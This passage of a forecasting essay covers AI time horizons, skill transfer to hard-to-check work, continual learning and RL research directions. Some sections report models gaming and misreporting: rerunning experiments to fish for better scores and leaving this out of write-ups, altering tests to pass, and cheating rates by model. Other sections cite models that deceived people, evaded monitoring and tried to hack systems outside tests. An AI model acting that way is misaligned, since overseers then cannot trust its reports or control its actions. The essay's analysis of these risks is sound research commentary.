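Suppose the 50% horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and a working month is 160 hours. The horizon then has to double twice to reach a working month. At 3.6 months per doubling, this takes 7.2 months, until June 2027.

Reaching an 80% chance of success on a month-long (160-hour) task takes longer than reaching a 50% chance. Under Ord's model, the 80% horizon is about 0.32 times the 50% horizon, so the 50% horizon would have to reach about 500 hours (160 ÷ 0.32), which is 3.6 doublings from 40 hours.

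| Doubling time | 50% success on a month-long task | 80% success, using Ord's model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 months (models since 2024, January estimate) | May 2027 | October 2027 |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 estimate) | June 2027 | December 2027 |
| 4.3 months (models since 2023, January estimate) | August 2027 | March 2028 |
| 7 months (original estimate) | January 2028 | January 2029 |

A twofold error in the starting value shifts the predicted dates by only one doubling time, or 3.6 months at the latest rate. METR put its usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the best models. If the true horizon in November was 20 hours, for example, every date in the table moves back by 3.6 months.

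These dates apply only to the kind of task in METR's collection. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections based on METR's chart with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

Even short extrapolations have been wrong. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after seeing the estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours in *i underestimated ai capabilities again*. The projected horizon of a working week in November is well above Cotra's original median, but at 3.6 months per doubling the horizon won't pass 100 hours until April 2027.

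Cotra also doubted that month-long horizons mean much. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to split between several people, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A month-long software project is much easier to divide, and Cotra suspected that most larger projects are collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. METR already counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, not as a thousand-hour task. If large projects are collections of shorter tasks, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to keep a project of any size going, with some agents managing the others.

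In that case the horizon could rise sharply once it passed a few weeks, and the extrapolated dates would be too late. Cotra thought splitting up long projects probably wouldn't fully work, because people on a long project benefit from understanding the whole of it. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who lack that understanding might itself take two months.

### Would the trend slow down?

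The seven-year delay that *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* predicted for month-long tasks rests on a formula that Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker derived in November 2025. They assumed that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that better algorithms come mainly from experiments, which need compute too. Because horizons and compute had both grown at steady rates since 2019, they concluded that

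growth rate of horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

If compute starts to take twice as long to double, so does the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the idea on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in training compute but use much the same algorithms. Horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, and one slope fitted both families fairly well. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers did not consider the evidence decisive.

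OpenAI's spending projections implied that its compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. This slowdown moved the formula's predicted date for 50% success on month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. The delay is longer for 80% success because more of the progress towards it would happen after the slowdown begins.

It is too early to test a slowdown that starts in 2028, but the forecast's starting point is already out of date. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, both milestones arrive by the end of 2027, before compute growth is due to slow, so any delay would affect longer tasks. The faster trend is also hard to reconcile with the formula, which implies that compute growth should have roughly doubled its pace for the doubling time to fall from seven months to 3.6. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, argues that companies got the faster progress without increasing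 their compute costs any faster than before.

The formula could still hold if, as the post suggests, the extra speed came from RL's growing share of compute. The author's best guess was that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once that share became large, and return to a doubling every seven months. Even then, two years of doubling every three and a half months would leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied, a lead of roughly two years.

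One commenter thought the slowdown might already have begun. At 80% reliability, progress after o3 seemed to have returned to its earlier slope, and Opus 4.6 lay close to the line through o3 and GPT-5.2. This would suggest noise had inflated the recent 50% estimates.

By November 2026 the predicted slowdown had not clearly appeared. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5.3 hours a year earlier. Growth from there would give about 17 hours with a seven-month doubling time and about 57 with a 3.5-month one. The reported time horizon of a working week is closer to the faster trend. But METR's tasks changed during the year, and if the result is too high by slightly more than a factor of two, it fits the slower trend. A doubling time fitted to several years of models is also slow to reflect a recent change.

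The forecast also allows for a slowdown in 2027. The horizon would grow from 40 hours in November 2026 to about 80 hours by June 2027 on the seven-month trend, or to about 160 hours on the latest trend. METR may find it hard to tell the two trends apart unless it can time people on many more long tasks.

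## Does skill learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work?

METR measures time horizons mostly on tasks that a program can score. RL also works best on such tasks, so the trend reflects progress on the work where models should improve fastest. Much valuable work can't be scored quickly. For example, a laboratory may need years to find out whether it chose a good research direction. Many forecasts of transformative AI therefore depend on whether the skill models gain on checkable tasks carries over to other work.

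Suppose a researcher spends 80% of the week on checkable work, and AI does that part ten times faster. If the rest takes as long as before, the week's work takes 28% of the original time, so the researcher is 3.6 times faster. Even if the checkable part took no time, the researcher would be only five times faster. If AI does the checkable part ten times faster and enough skill carries over to halve the time for the rest, the researcher is 5.6 times faster.

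So far, models have done well on unfamiliar tasks with a clear goal, but worse when an expert has to judge the result.

### Unfamiliar tasks with clear goals

General-purpose language models can now control a simulated humanoid robot. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gave them ten tasks in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. OpenAI hasn't published all the environments it trains on, so the model may have practised similar tasks. If it hadn't, skills it learned from text and code carried over to a very different kind of work.

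ARC-AGI-3 is a more direct test of learning something new, because players have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. GPT-6 Astra plays these games more efficiently than the typical person who succeeds at them, which is hard to explain if RL only teaches a model to repeat the tasks it practised. But developers can build many similar games, and practising on those might improve a model's performance.

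Long commercial games also require a player to remember what happened many hours earlier. According to Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, one of its models finished the role-playing game Pokémon Blue in 2025 with help from software that described the game to it. The first run took 813 hours and the second about half that, while a child can finish the game in a few dozen hours. Pokémon is also a poor test of unfamiliar work because there are many guides to it online.

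In all these tests, the player can usually see whether an action helped, for example because the robot falls over or the level ends. The tests are therefore good evidence that skills carry over to new settings, but much weaker evidence about work where good results are hard to tell from bad ones.

### Work that people have to judge

Kinniment and colleagues included some less checkable work in METR's November 2026 update. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability for METR's researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Their opinion is a fair measure of usefulness because they would have used the tests, though they may have overlooked a good idea.

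The designs are improving, though. METR rated the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design can apparently come close to the required standard and still not be worth using. As Faisal notes, METR has only a few judgement tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve at them.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) used a dataset of this kind, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release. LMCA contains more than a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. The benchmark compares the score a model gives each argument with the score experts give it.

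Companies see a similar gap in their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. In the internal figures Naam used for his comparison, the 80% time horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts he was criticising would predict.

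The lack of an automatic check is only one possible reason for that gap. An employee's request may leave out background that a colleague would know, or depend on old, badly documented software. A model could fail such a task even if a program could score the result perfectly.

Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It did not find the same speed-up on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark that gives models no external tools. A program can score WeirdML too, but recent RL training has not focused on models working without tools. This suggests that some gains from RL are limited to tasks similar to those developers train on, even among checkable tasks. The evidence is thin, because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the first reasoning models.

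### Can a model rediscover a research result?

InnovationEval tests a longer piece of research, in which a model has to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper it has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results, from a test based on a paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a way for a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

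The researchers gave Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. The goal was to beat a strong existing training method. Each model had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next.

On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar running times and counted only the part of the method that was within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all.

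Both models knowingly made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best result. Suppose a technique has no effect, and luck typically moves the score by one point either way. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, so reporting only that run makes the technique look helpful. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up did not mention its own.

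Newer models fell short of the SDPO paper's result, although they had probably seen the paper during training. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 fell short even when the researchers gave it the paper's text. The models therefore had trouble carrying out the idea once they had it.

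InnovationEval is often relevant to arguments about uncheckable work, but it had a numerical score. It was difficult because each experiment was slow, expensive and noisy, so the models could test few ideas and could mistake luck for progress. Much real research is like this. However, one paper is a small sample, and Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than those from a year earlier.

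### Is hard-to-check work only a few years behind?

Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is harder to check, and that sceptics often confuse being worse at a task with improving slowly at it. On LMCA, for example, models have improved steadily for three years. If the trend since 2023 continues, they will match human experts in the first half of 2028.

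Todd finds similar progress elsewhere. On Harvey LAB, a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Models have also become better at designing machine-learning experiments that reach a given result with less compute, which is one way to measure research taste. In a *New York Times* quiz, readers preferred AI writing to passages by famous novelists more than half the time.

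These examples vary in how informative they are. A benchmark for experiment design produces a numerical score, so developers could use much the same method for RL. Scoring arguments as experts do may depend on good judgement, but it may also depend on a good sense of what experts tend to like. A writer who can produce a short passage that pleases a reader may not be able to write a coherent novel. The legal benchmark is closer to ordinary work, and the best model failed more than four-fifths of its tasks.

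They also don't show how the progress happened. Suppose a company hires lawyers to write detailed marking guides, then has a second model use them to mark practice cases for RL. Its model may become excellent at law without any skill carrying over from mathematics. Todd counts such training as part of the case for continued progress, because checkability is a matter of degree and the usual methods still work when checking takes longer. He also thinks skills carry over from more checkable tasks to less checkable ones.

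Which of these explanations is right makes little difference to a forecast of whether AI will do legal work, but the cost and speed of automating the whole economy depend on it. If skills carry over widely, developers can train on mathematics and code and get much of the rest cheaply. Otherwise, they need new training environments and more experts to grade the work, for thousands of kinds of work.

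### Patel's argument about learning on the job

People avoid this problem by learning each job as they do it. Dwarkesh Patel argued in an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that companies had not replaced more workers mainly because models can't do the same. Patel had spent over a hundred hours building tools that used language models to edit transcripts and choose clips for the podcast, and he rated the models' work about five out of ten. Human editors might start at a similar level, but they notice what the audience likes and improve over months, whereas a model starts each session with the same abilities.

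Patel compared giving a model written instructions to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries once and makes a mistake. The teacher sends the student away, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to the next student, who has never touched the instrument. However often the teacher rewrites the notes, no student will play well on the first attempt.

Models can learn a user's preferences during a session, as Patel acknowledged, but they have trouble retaining what they learn. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, summarised long sessions to save space, and Patel found that it sometimes undid a hard-won improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

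RL can change a model permanently, but someone has to build an environment first. Patel's editors did not need a separate environment for every part of their work. In December 2025 he used this contrast to make an argument about AGI timelines. Companies were paying for environments that taught models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued that this spending was pointless if models would soon learn such skills on the job, and that AGI was not close if they wouldn't.

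In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, including tracking down missing receipts. He gave the same odds that it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. If AI progress stopped immediately, he expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear.

### Replies to Patel

One writer of *AI 2027*, a scenario about the rapid automation of AI research, agreed with much of the essay but gave AI a 50% chance of learning on the job by the end of 2028. He expected AI to write software at a superhuman level by then and to speed up other research, including research on better ways to learn. In his scenario, companies first retrain their models weekly on data from real work, then daily, and only later find a more elegant method.

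Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed with Patel that AI would have dramatic effects around 2032, but disagreed that RL is fundamentally unlike human learning. He thought people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that RL works the same way. In his view, current models do this worse than people because they learn less from each attempt and are less able to judge whether they did well, especially once training creates an incentive to overrate their work. He expected both weaknesses to shrink gradually.

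He also thought that other failings limited most useful work. In mid-2025 agents could not match a software engineer who had three hours, usually because they were confused or planned badly. For Patel's podcast tasks, some ordinary fine-tuning and a little RL would probably be enough, but no company had made this easy to use.

The argument about environments also has an economic answer. Training a model on Excel improves every copy of it, whereas a person who learns Excel improves only their own skills. A $1 million environment that benefits a million copies costs a dollar per copy. A company might reasonably pay that even if each copy could eventually have learned the skill by itself. Spending on environments therefore shows that models can't yet learn such skills cheaply on the job, but it is weaker evidence of how soon they will.

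Greenblatt estimated that a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10²³ FLOP of computation and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ FLOP soon, which is more than 3,000 lifetimes. A system that learned as much as a top human expert from the same experience and computation could therefore soon become vastly superhuman. He expected companies to automate AI research before they reached that level of sample efficiency, by using far more data and practice than a person gets.

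### What can models learn after release?

The ARC-AGI-3 result suggests that models have become very good at learning within a session. A model that needs fewer actions than most people to master a new game has learned something from those actions. But continual learning means lasting improvement, and playing the game doesn't change the model's parameters. Unless software saves notes for it, the model has to learn the same game again next time.

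A crude form of lasting improvement already exists. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes how Cursor retrained its code-suggestion model throughout the day according to whether programmers accepted the suggestions. One resulting version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. This is learning from deployment, much like the weekly updates in *AI 2027*. But it relied on an unusually convenient signal, since programmers accepted or rejected each of hundreds of millions of suggestions a day. The model also learned what programmers like on average, while Patel wanted an editor who would learn the needs of one small podcast.

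Steven Byrnes's objection that a model can't acquire years of new ideas from its context alone is still unresolved. Short games can't test it, so someone would have to leave a model in one job for several months and measure whether it outperforms a fresh copy with the same notes.

### Why Patel changed his mind

By November 2026, Patel expected AI to match the best human researchers at AI research within a couple of years, and possibly within months. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicts that AI will then match the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away.

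His main reason was progress in mathematics. Language models had struggled with school competitions in 2024, but by autumn 2026 OpenAI had used AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel had once wondered why models that knew so much did not connect ideas from different fields and make discoveries. They had started doing so in mathematics on a large scale.

Toby Ord objected that proof is only part of mathematics, and that there was little evidence of AI asking powerful new questions or founding new fields. Patel replied that this matters less in AI research. A mathematician may value a theorem mainly for the theory it leads to, but an AI company is happy with any change that makes training cheaper or the model better, even if nobody understands why it works. Persistence and knowledge of neighbouring fields also help in AI research, and models have plenty of both.

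He illustrates this with the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher at Anthropic, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier from ideas already available. A system that kept trying combinations of known ideas might find many such designs.

If AI can automate AI research because that research is checkable, it might then discover how to learn other tasks, which would largely bypass the problem of carry-over. Todd similarly suggests that the search for more efficient learning algorithms is probably a checkable task and could succeed within a year. Patel also cites evidence that AI is already speeding up research at leading companies.

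Patel's argument is weakest where it compares experiments to proofs. A computer can check a finished proof quickly and with near certainty, but a training run may take days and still give an ambiguous answer. InnovationEval tested research that should suit Patel's argument, with a numerical target and plenty of older ideas to combine, but Sol and Fable 5 did badly. Later models may do much better. For now, though, AI's results in mathematics are stronger evidence of what it can do with quick, reliable checks than of what it can do with slow ones.

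### Two cases for a different way of learning

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, think AI should learn mainly from its own experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human writing is running out as a source of progress and can't teach a system what people don't yet know. They want agents that act in the world and keep learning from one long stream of experience for years.

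One proposal for tasks that are hard to check is to base rewards on the consequences of an agent's actions. Someone who eats a cake can tell whether the recipe is good, while a rater who only reads the recipe has to guess. An agent that helps a user get fitter could learn from heart rate, sleep and exercise. The user would set the goal, and a separate network would compute a reward from that goal and the measurements, adjusting the reward if the user was unhappy.

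This would make far more work checkable, but it would not make the checks faster. A fitness agent may wait months for the results of its advice, so the usual difficulties of delayed reward remain. Silver and Sutton gave no date for superhuman agents, but they believed that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation. They thought progress could be rapid once developers shifted their effort.

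Byrnes expects a bigger break with current methods. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that the human brain uses a powerful learning algorithm that researchers have not yet found, and that language models are unlikely to match it by imitating what it produces. He guesses that the missing method is probably 5 to 25 years away, between 2030 and 2050.

He also thinks a system based on this method might look unimpressive until shortly before it became superhuman. If so, time horizons and scores on judgement tasks will give little warning, because they measure a different kind of system. That makes his forecast hard to test. It would become less plausible if language models began to do original work in open-ended fields. Slow progress on such work would support it, but wouldn't show when the system he expects might arrive.

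Byrnes also disagrees with Silver and Sutton about what goals their agents would learn. An agent rewarded based on a user's measurements and approval can get more reward by helping the user, but also by influencing the measurements or manipulating the user. Language models already have a milder version of this problem.

### When a model learns to fool the grader

RL makes high-scoring behaviour more common, whether or not the developer wanted it. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts at a programming task cheat, perhaps by altering the tests. Cheating attempts pass 90% of the time, and honest ones 20%. If each round of training makes the model copy its passing attempts, the odds of cheating rise 4.5-fold each time. The model cheats in about 48% of attempts after three rounds and 95% after five. By then its pass rate has risen from 21% to 86%, but it is no better at programming.

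The grader therefore limits how much real skill RL can teach. Once cheating becomes the easiest way to raise the score, further training makes the model better at cheating. With code, a developer can often find the trick and fix the tests, but this is much harder with an essay or a business plan, where the judge is usually a person or a second model. This is why Greenblatt emphasized a model's ability to check itself reliably.

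Current models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan measured this for AI agents in 25 scenarios (*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, December 2026).

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable models cheat least, so strong RL training does not have to produce a model that cheats often. The cheating rates of Google's two models differ almost eightfold, which suggests that developers have considerable control over the problem. But these rates were measured on finished models, so they don't show how much of a model's reward during training came from cheating.

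Even a low rate of cheating matters if people rely on a model for long periods without checking it. If Fable 5.2 cheated on 4.1% of ordinary tasks, it would have a 57% chance of cheating at least once in 20 separate tasks. Ordinary tasks may offer less incentive to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios, so the true rate could be much lower.

Cheating is also easier to count when the tester knows what it looks like. Owen and Bye found the repeated training runs in InnovationEval by examining the models' work. The write-ups barely mentioned the runs or left them out. On a task without a reliable check, the same behaviour could earn reward during training and then go unnoticed in a test.

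## Which research directions would speed up or slow down each route?

RL can teach a model only what its tasks reward, so progress on the combined route depends on having enough good tasks, efficient ways to practise and graders that are hard to exploit. Research on these problems could also help agents that learn from reward alone, while better pre-training would help simulation. A policy that limits text prediction may push developers towards RL.

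### Building environments in bulk

Microsoft AI (2026) writes that pre-training gave its MAI-Thinking-1 model knowledge and broad skill at prediction but did not specify how the model should behave or solve long tasks. The model learned to reason and use tools through RL, which requires environments.

Developers can make a training environment by removing a feature from a working program, asking a model to restore it, and grading the result with the program's own tests. A language model can do most of the work of building these environments. MindStudio's *Are AI Labs Losing Control of Model Training?*, a blog post by a software vendor, reports that the developer of the GLM models already has agents generate their own training environments.

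Many automatically built tasks will be useless, because a task that the model always passes or always fails gives GRPO no training signal. But usable tasks could be cheap even if most attempts fail. If an agent spends $10 on each attempt to build an environment, and one in ten is valid and suitably difficult, a billion dollars would buy ten million usable environments.

Checking training environments may be the harder problem. Anthropic has thousands of them, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. If 1% of 5,000 environments reward cheating, a model can practise cheating in 50 of them. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a related mistake, in which training rewards depended on the model's written reasoning.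 That can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to a grader. In what it calls wild speculation, the post suggests that many teams were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking them all.

The best evidence for what this kind of training can do comes from OpenAI. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of improvement came from RL and other training after the base model was finished. Environments contributed to that improvement, but so did more compute and better algorithms. More environments mainly help the combination, since an agent starting from scratch would almost never earn a reward in them.

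### Practising inside a learned model

Some practice remains slow or dangerous even if a developer builds more environments. An agent can practise on the predictions of a *world model* instead of in the real world. A world model is a network trained on recordings to predict what will happen after each action. The most striking result so far is Dreamer 4, which learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft this way. Similarly, an agent can practise conversation with a language model that plays a customer.

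Prediction errors limit how long each practice run in a world model can last. If the model predicts each second correctly 99.9% of the time, a ten-minute run stays accurate to the end in 55% of cases and an hour-long run in only 3%. RL makes this worse because it trains the agent to exploit any error that increases its reward, as it does with unrealistic simulated customers.

Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed, who founded Oak Lab, think no simulator can avoid the problem. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep correcting its approximations as it acts. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital summarises the hypothesis on a podcast page, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. A developer could partly meet this objection by retraining the world model on fresh recordings, but someone or something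 would still have to collect them.

World models would do most for full RL agents, especially robots, though recordings of people at work would bring human examples back in.

### Learning from stored experience

PPO and GRPO are *on-policy* methods, which means they learn from attempts by the current version of the model and then largely discard them. An *off-policy* method can learn from any record of what happened, however old. Q-learning, which trained the corridor robot, is the best-known example.

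Seohong Park, who works mainly on off-policy RL, writes in *Q-learning is not yet scalable* that a real robot would need more than several months to generate as much experience as RL on a language model uses. A person would also have to be there day and night to reset it. Off-policy methods need less new experience because they reuse old experience, and one taught a robot dog to walk in 20 minutes.

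Q-learning breaks down on long tasks. Each update relies on the program's own estimate of the best value in the next state, and that estimate tends to be too high. For example, two actions might both be worth 5 points, with each estimate equally likely to be 1 point too high or too low. At least one estimate is 6 in three cases out of four, so the higher of the two averages 5.5. The half-point error passes back to the previous state, which adds another. Over 100 steps without discounting, the total could reach 50 points. The corridor robot could correct its errors by trying each move again, but a program that learns only from recordings can't test the actions it overrates.

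Park's team tested whether enough data would solve the problem. They used difficult simulated tasks in which a robot moves cubes, solves puzzles or walks through a maze. Some tasks took more than 1,000 steps. To remove other possible causes of failure, the team had the programs learn from recordings, so they did not have to explore. The recordings covered everything needed to solve the tasks, and the programs received the exact positions of objects instead of images.

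None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, even with a billion data points, 1,000 times the usual amount. Their scores often levelled off far below the best possible, and neither larger networks nor longer training fixed this.

Only shortening the horizon made a large difference, as it did for language models on long tasks. The simplest technique adds up the recorded rewards from several steps before it uses an estimate. If it takes ten steps at a time, a 100-step task has only ten estimates that can add error, and the 50-point error above falls to 5. But on a 1,000-step task the error is 50 again, so Park thinks such techniques only postpone the problem. Methods in which one policy sets subgoals for another worked better than this technique.

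Park estimates that current Q-learning is limited to roughly 100 meaningful decisions, and he considers a method without that limit the most important missing piece in machine learning. He suggests, among other options, learning a world model from stored data and running on-policy RL inside it, because both steps already improve with more data and compute.

Success would help full RL agents most, since real-world practice is their scarcest resource. It could also help the combination, because companies could keep training their agents on records of past work, which would be a step towards continual learning. Park's experiments don't show whether a language model would fail in the same way, because his programs had no pre-training.

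### Grading work that has no answer key

When a program can't check an answer, developers usually have a second model grade it. *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, describes a case in which RL with a learned grader first improved a model's summaries. With too much training, the summaries turned into near-gibberish and human ratings fell, but the grader's scores stayed high.

An imperfect grader can still be useful. If it marks a random 20% of answers wrongly, a good answer passes 80% of the time and a bad one 20%, so training still favours good answers, only more slowly. A consistent mistake, such as always passing answers that sound confident, is much more damaging because more training just makes the answers sound more confident.

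Detailed marking guides can reduce such mistakes. A grader asked "Is this a good contract?" may judge the style, while "Does the contract state who pays if the goods arrive late?" has a fairly clear answer. But an expert has to think of the right questions, and a contract can satisfy all of them and still contain a disastrous clause. Rewards based on consequences, which Silver and Sutton propose, might catch that clause, but only after a long wait.

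UserRL's success with simulated users is one of the more encouraging results, but conversations about travel are still very different from choosing a research direction. Better graders would help the combined route most, because a language model can already attempt almost any written task and mainly lacks a reliable score for its attempts. Better graders could also help pure simulation a little, by picking the best of a base model's many attempts.

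### A sudden improvement in prediction

Pre-training has also sped up. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the *perplexity* of OpenAI's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It equals e raised to the power of the average loss, so a loss of 0.90 gives a perplexity of about 2.5. The model is then as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing between 2.5 equally likely options.

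Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend in which pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the faster decline continues, it will make base models better simulators and give RL a stronger starting point.

The measurements come from a small set of OpenAI's own code. Toby Ord suspects they may exaggerate the change. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) describes this as possible but unlikely.

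### Betting on experience alone

David Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that wants to reach superintelligence through RL. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia Capital, one of the company's main investors, describes what Silver calls a *superlearner*, a system that discovers everything from its own experience, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs. The system is meant to learn from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it", without pre-training or imitation.

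Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest ever first funding round, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* (2026). Its head of RL, Junhyuk Oh, worked on the program that discovered its own learning rule. Kahn infers from this that the company will try to automate some of its RL research.

Sutton's Oak Lab also wants agents to learn from their own experience rather than from people. But if Sutton and Javed are right that the real world is too complex for any simulator, an agent could master Ineffable's artificial world and still fail outside it. Also, the more human knowledge designers build into that world, the less we could conclude from an agent's success about learning from reward alone.

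An agent that reached general RL competence without seeing any human text or demonstrations would be a convincing success. It would show that the combination's lead owed a lot to how much companies had spent on it. An agent that mastered only its own world would be a larger-scale version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games.

Failure would be harder to interpret, because it might mean that the idea is wrong, that the world was too simple or that the money ran out. Ineffable's entire first funding round is about as much as Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments in one year.

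### Is RL the more dangerous route?

*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a LessWrong essay from late 2024, argues that developers should not use open-ended RL to make models more capable. Its author has no objection to preference training that makes a model helpful, or to software that links many calls to a language model. The argument has several parts:

- A predictor learns to match human writing, so training puts only weak pressure on it to surpass people. RL rewards solving the problem and has no reason to stop at the human level.
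- A predictor learns to produce a good next token. RL rewards planning, and strategic deception is one kind of plan.
- People can read a predictor's reasoning in plain language. Once reward depends on the final answer, the reasoning may no longer show how the model reached it, and could even carry hidden information.

Later events gave this case some support. The Chinese commentary *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) cites a November 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in situations they had not trained on. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* reports that Anthropic paused its highest-risk RL work after a series of incidents in which Claude models undergoing tests tried to hack real systems outside the test.

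One reply is that training a model only to predict doesn't guarantee safety. A base model can simulate a swindler, and the model that turned malicious after training on insecure code learned from examples, not rewards. Pure prediction also becomes less reassuring as it improves, because people will ask for superhuman results even if the training text contains none.

Better prediction may weaken oversight too. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects that as perplexity falls further, the main methods of checking whether models are aligned will work less well and models will more often realise they are being tested. If so, avoiding RL would not keep a model's reasoning easy to monitor.

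Marks and colleagues' work suggests that RL on a language model usually adapts a human-like character that was already there. An agent trained from scratch has no such character, so a developer who worries about RL has reason to prefer applying it to a language model over building a superlearner. This depends on how much RL a developer can apply before the character is lost, which nobody knows.

The essay is most persuasive about incentives, since RL rewards whatever passes the grader. It is less persuasive as a plan, because a company that gave up RL now would fall far behind, and the author admits having been too optimistic that companies would build better products without more capable underlying models.

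### Would licensing training data favour RL?

In the 2022 copyright discussion, one commenter worried that making developers license training text could push them towards RL agents, which need far less text.

The size of the effect would depend on the price. At $1 per million tokens, 15 trillion tokens would cost $15 million, a small expense for a leading developer. At $100 per million, or about $13 for a long book, they would cost $1.5 billion. That could shut out universities and small companies but probably not the largest developers. A rule that let each author refuse would have a stronger effect, because some text might not be available at any price.

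Few developers would respond by starting again with pure RL, because it would be much easier to train an existing base model further, as OpenAI did for 18 months with GPT-4o. Unless the rule also covered existing models, it would first raise RL's share of the combination. RL also involves copyrighted material, since many environments contain other people's software and many world models learn from other people's videos. Only something like Ineffable's superlearner would largely escape the rule, and that route is too far behind for a licence fee to put it ahead.

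### Capping perplexity

In late 2026, a very similar argument arose over a proposal to limit AI itself. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross one until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's reasoning. He expected major new abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

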